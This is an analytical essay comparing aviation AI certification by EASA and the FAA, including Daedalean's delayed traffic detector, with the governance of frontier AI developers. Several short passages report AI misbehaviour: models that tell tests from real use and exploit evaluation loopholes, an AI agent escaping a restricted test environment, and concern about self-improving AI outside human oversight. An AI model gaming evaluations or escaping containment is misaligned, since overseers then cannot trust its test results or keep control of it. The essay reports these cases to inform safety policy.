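EASA wants general rules in place before it approves many products. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by how much is left to people. Level 0 AI processes information without being linked to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI can act under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. According to Avionics News (2023), Daedalean's traffic detector is Level 1 because it helps a pilot who remains in charge. It also has assurance level C, which belongs to the separate DO-178C scale.

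On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. A second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second.

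EASA's guidance is developing faster than its rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which sets out the evidence it expects from applicants. The new version extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit logic, and Level 3 systems, whose human user might be far away or absent. But the products closest to being used are more modest. One finalist in a competition at EASA's September conference was a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options, and its developer emphasised that the pilot still makes the decisions.

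The FAA began work on machine learning around 2021, a few years after EASA, and prefers to learn from individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap keeps existing procedures wherever they work and starts with low-risk uses. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and the FAA will consider only learned AI at first. If an application raises a new problem, the FAA and the company agree on what evidence will be enough and record this in an issue paper.

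Collins Aerospace, whose chief executive was doubtful in 2019 about certifying AI, has since obtained one of these agreements. Its system uses a small neural network, in place of a slower conventional algorithm, to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because a failure would matter little, which put it at level D. The company described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard this as proof that existing procedures can accommodate machine learning, though it is weaker evidence for systems more critical than advisory tools.

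The two regulators also differ over the draft standard. The FAA thinks it concentrates too much on how a company develops a model and too little on the finished product. For a traffic detector, the FAA would want measurements of how often the system errs, how sensitive it is to small changes in the image and how it behaves outside its intended conditions. EASA also asks for test results, so they differ mostly in emphasis. EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late for its own rules.

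Neither approach has settled the matter. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, still recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. The research it covers ended in September 2024.

### Daedalean's moving deadline

Daedalean applied to certify its traffic detector in December 2021. By April 2022 both regulators had issued papers on how they would assess it, and Daedalean then drew up a roadmap with certification expected in 2023. The company also hoped to reach level B in 2024 with a system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. Warwick later reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected approval of the traffic detector at the end of 2024 or early in 2025.

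In June 2025 the target date was the end of that year, according to AIN's sponsored article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025). Daedalean had by then passed two of the four audits its software needed. Gouverneur was still aiming for the end of the year when Scerri's interview appeared in August. AOPA's article from that autumn also counts two completed audits and reports that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation.

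In January 2026 the Dutch defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million. Destinus (2026) promised to continue the civil work but moved Gouverneur to a post overseeing military programmes. The company calls Daedalean's technology "certified" in its announcement but names no certificate, regulator or date. It is unclear whether either regulator has approved the traffic detector since.

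Daedalean was a young company predicting how long an untried process would take, and it had reason to sound confident to customers and investors, so the delays do not show that the regulators were too strict or that the product was unsafe. One company also does not represent the whole industry. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that EASA's first approval might instead go to a system that warns pilots when they risk running off the end of a runway.

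### Who pushed the standards up?

Some of this looks like the slow race to the top that Hunt described. Daedalean invested in assurance before any rule required it and helped EASA develop the method. According to AOPA, it then expected other developers to seek its advice on certification. Early investors in TEVV should gain this kind of advantage. Rival manufacturers also cooperate on the standard. The committee's two chairs come from Airbus and Thales, and Bezzecchi and colleagues include engineers from rival helicopter makers Airbus Helicopters and Leonardo. There is no sign that either regulator relaxed its requirements to help Daedalean meet a deadline.

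But regulators and legislators seem to have done more than competing companies to bring about these standards. EASA's proposed rules respond to a law, and certification is compulsory for civil avionics. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue for a common standard largely because separate American and European approvals could make machine learning too expensive to use. Even a firm with no interest in safety would want a single approval for that reason. The roughly 1,800 comments on the draft standard would be better evidence of companies' motives, since they might show which companies asked for stricter requirements and which for looser ones.

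EASA developed learning assurance with Daedalean, a company that would soon need its approval. The partnership gave the regulator practical knowledge it could hardly have got otherwise. It also gave Daedalean a chance to favour requirements that suited its own technology, though nothing in the public record suggests that it did. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's engineers brought similar benefits and risks.

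The rewards of going first are also uncertain. Daedalean's owners sold it for a substantial sum, but the buyer makes cruise missiles and interceptors, and military uses may account for much of the price. Gouverneur had already told Scerri that military markets without certification were "excellent proving grounds" for the company's products. This is hard to reconcile with Hunt's impression that military avionics was more conservative than civil avionics. Lighter rules may have helped draw the technology towards defence, although Europe's demand for weapons is at least as likely a reason.

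It is too early to measure any gain in safety. A newly approved system would need years of service before its accident record meant much, and until then the only evidence is test results and reviewers' judgement of them. Delaying a product that works could also lead to avoidable collisions, for example if a pilot had no camera to warn of a nearby glider because the system was still awaiting approval. A poor product could make flying less safe by distracting pilots with false alarms or giving them a reason to stop looking out of the window.

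## The recommendations and their use for AI developers

Gupta reports that Hunt called on policymakers to invest more in testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for AI, and on regulators to cooperate on safety standards and encourage firms to share information about system failures. Firms that pay for safety early could gain an advantage later, when evidence that their systems are safe lets them use AI in safety-critical roles. Governments and AI companies have since taken several steps that resemble these recommendations, though nothing suggests that Hunt's report prompted them.

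Hunt preferred aviation to nuclear power as a test case because firms compete differently in the two industries. Applying aviation's lessons to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, requires the same caution about differences in competition. Gupta limits the main finding to aviation and suggests only that some of its lessons might apply to other fields where safety is essential.

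### Public investment in testing

In 2020 there was no agreed way to show that an AI system was safe enough to fly. A firm that develops one pays for the work, but its rivals can copy the method once a regulator accepts it. That is a good reason for public investment, although Gupta does not say whether it was Hunt's reason.

Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues at CSET later identified the same need in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (2024). They concluded that the FAA already had the legal power to govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control, but that American agencies lacked expert staff and agreed ways to test AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed both problems, but the next administration revoked it in 2025, as Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology still offers a voluntary framework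 for managing AI risks, but the framework sets no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

More money will help only if the tests work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Aircraft engineers do not have to worry that a sensor will detect a test and perform better during it.

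### Common standards and shared failures

An airliner has to satisfy regulators wherever it lands. Gupta therefore stresses that countries should measure safety in comparable ways and recognise each other's findings, so that differing rules do not disrupt the movement of capital and labour. Sharing information about failures lets firms learn from each other's accidents.

AI models cross borders more easily than aircraft do. On 9 November 2026, six states and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris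 Call*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement was too weak.

Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories of the Call, along with companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert system without them would miss many of the incidents most worth knowing about. However, the Call remains open to new signatories, and the White House has separately taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

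California and New York have gone further by making reports compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But other developers can learn from these reports only if the state agencies share the lessons.

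### Starting where failure matters least

According to Gupta, Hunt advised starting with less critical uses such as route planning. If a route planner makes a poor suggestion, a person can usually correct it. Firms and regulators also learn what evidence to ask for, and have a tested process ready when someone proposes AI for flight control.

This works because an aircraft system has a fixed job, so a program that recommends altitudes cannot also land the plane. But a general-purpose model can draft a letter for one customer and help another break into a computer network, so a developer that releases it for harmless uses must rely on safeguards to prevent harmful ones.

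Frontier developers may even reverse Hunt's order. Their own researchers can use a new model before the public does, including to build its successor. Anthropic and OpenAI are especially worried about this use, because AI that improves itself without human oversight could become hard to control. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait gives evaluators some time, but far less than the years of experience Hunt had in mind.

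### Does early investment pay?

In aviation, companies that invest early in TEVV gain an advantage because certification keeps less prepared rivals out of the market. Without that barrier, a careless company can skip the testing that a careful company pays for and still sell its product.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes another way that safety can benefit a company. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and the press can exert similar pressure.

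Airlines objected when Airbus advertised its aircraft as safer than Boeing's, whereas Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to recruit. Competing openly on safety could reward careful companies, but it favours practices that outsiders can see and admire, which may not be the ones that prevent accidents. The evidence about Anthropic is also Amodei's account of his own company, without figures, and he says that a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition is "very real".

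Government purchasing could provide a stronger incentive. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require independent audits of the AI they buy, with strong requirements for health and defence. A developer without a good audit would then lose sales, much as an aircraft manufacturer does without certification.

### How frontier AI differs from aviation

The United States has no equivalent of aircraft certification for general-purpose AI models, not even a weakened check like the one on the 737 MAX, whose certifiers Boeing influenced. In 2023 two senators proposed a body that would license developers of these models, but by early 2026 Congress had passed no binding AI law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the largest models, although a legal scholar cited by Levy and Perl says the companies it covers largely certify themselves. China requires security assessments of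 some generative AI services, mainly because of their influence on political discussion. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, but most such measures remained voluntary.

Certification also depends on knowing what a system is for. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that safety engineers identify possible harms, estimate how likely and severe they are, and reduce the risk to a level that society will tolerate in a defined environment. That level differs between civil and military use, even for the same aircraft. A general-purpose model has no single environment for which engineers could do this.

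Levy and Perl still want AI regulators to set numerical limits on failure, as aviation does. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. Testers would then make small random changes to sample inputs and estimate how often the model fails. On collision-avoidance networks of about 300 units, small enough to check exactly, the estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities.

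It would be much harder to test a frontier model this way. The method sets the margin of error with a formula, Hoeffding's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, testers need about 1.84/*t*² independent samples to be 95% sure that their average is within *t* of the true value. A margin of one percentage point takes about 18,000 samples, and a tenth of a point takes 1.8 million. Either margin could still be too wide to reveal a rare catastrophic failure. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks from their calculation, though misuse is one of the main dangers of frontier AI.

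Nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under aviation's DO-178 standard. This is reassuring about coding errors but less so about design, because MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to both 737 MAX crashes, was doing what its designers had specified.

An airliner crash is public and investigators can usually trace its causes, but AI harms are often harder to attribute. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes a series of "AI-powered or suspected-to-be-AI-powered hacks". The victim of a hack may never learn which model, if any, the attacker used. Other incidents happen inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see what is happening there. Anthropic has since begun working with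 outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees'.

Airlines share the reputational damage from an accident, but it is unclear whether AI developers would. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. AI still spread faster than the personal computer had, reaching at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026. Ordinary incidents therefore do not seem to frighten people away from AI as a whole, though a disaster might.

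Liability is also weaker for AI, partly because harm is hard to attribute. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would clarify who is covered. Even clear rules have limited force for the worst outcomes. Boeing survived its penalties, but a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so the threat of damages cannot fully reflect a catastrophe that costs society far more.

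Finally, aviation standards develop much more slowly than frontier AI. SAE and EUROCAE have been working on theirs since 2019, and a frontier AI standard that took seven years to write would describe models that nobody used any more. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

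### Competition among AI developers in late 2026

Grey and Segerie, who work at CeSIA, argue that races between developers push them to release systems before testing them adequately. They reproduce a scorecard from the summer of 2025 on which none of seven developers scored above a D for its preparations against extreme risks. But we can't tell from the low marks whether competition caused them. Developers' decisions to slow down, and what they say they lose by doing so, are more direct evidence of competition's effect.

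OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

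If these accounts are accurate, both companies slowed down without a law requiring it, so competition has not made restraint impossible. But short pauses by two companies are weak evidence about longer ones, and nobody outside the companies has measured what they lost by pausing.

Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the same limits to apply to all developers so that cautious ones do not fall behind. Askell and colleagues described this collective action problem in 2019. But in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders also credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

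The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gives the correct continuation a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Better models score lower, so each developer would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

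OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own figures a week earlier. He accepts that the figures help competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic replied with its own figures on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but says this one misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy for developers to game, and would push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity does not capture. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

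OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism will be too harsh if the companies agree on figures, but so far they have not. Even an agreed figure would not by itself show that an AI system is safe, just as a cap on engine power does not show that an aircraft is safe.

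Exchanging figures may still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find restraint easier to sustain when they can see each other's progress. But rivals limit what they reveal. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could accelerate other developers. Companies' public statements may also differ from their lobbying. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that some of OpenAI's earlier ideas on auditing and incident reporting were good, but pointed to its executives' work with a political committee that promotes industry-friendly policies.

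### What AI developers could borrow

Aviation firms compete hard but still let outsiders examine confidential designs, and AI developers could do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and prospective buyers under strict terms. It proposes four assurance levels, which rise with the confidence that an audit can justify, whereas the levels in aviation's DO-178C rise with the harm that a failure could cause. The first level matches the best current practice. The second relies less on the company's word and is a near-term goal for the leading developers. The upper two are not yet feasible.

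A sceptic could object that a voluntary auditor can only write a report, unlike a regulator, which can ground an aircraft. Developers would also pay their auditors, and so might have power over them, as Boeing had over the employees who certified its designs. The proposal partly addresses these concerns through disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before auditors and developers can hire each other's staff, and a public body to oversee the auditors. But auditors still could not stop a release unless a government made a satisfactory audit a condition of sale, or at least of its own purchases.

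Critics of the comparison with aviation can fairly say that certification suits products that rarely change. If regulators tried to certify every version of a frontier model the way they certify an airliner, they would either block nearly all of them or approve them after a superficial look. One answer is to audit the company as well as the model. A developer's security, staff incentives and decision-making change more slowly than its software, and auditors could return after a major release or a serious incident. But a well-run company can still misjudge a model, so these audits would supplement tests of the model rather than replace them.

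Strict approval can also delay useful products. The National Academies observe that the Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline would accept today, and that setting the tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation. Aviation partly avoids this by setting few requirements for software whose failure would do little harm. That compromise is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may have both trivial and dangerous uses.

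The comparison is most useful where a model becomes part of a product with a fixed function. Corrigan and colleagues argue that existing agencies should regulate AI in their own sectors, because those agencies know their industries and can act sooner than a new agency could. The FAA could then require the same evidence for a cockpit adviser whether an avionics firm or a frontier developer trained its model. Corrigan and colleagues concede that some chatbots may not fit under any agency. This approach also would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally to build its next model.
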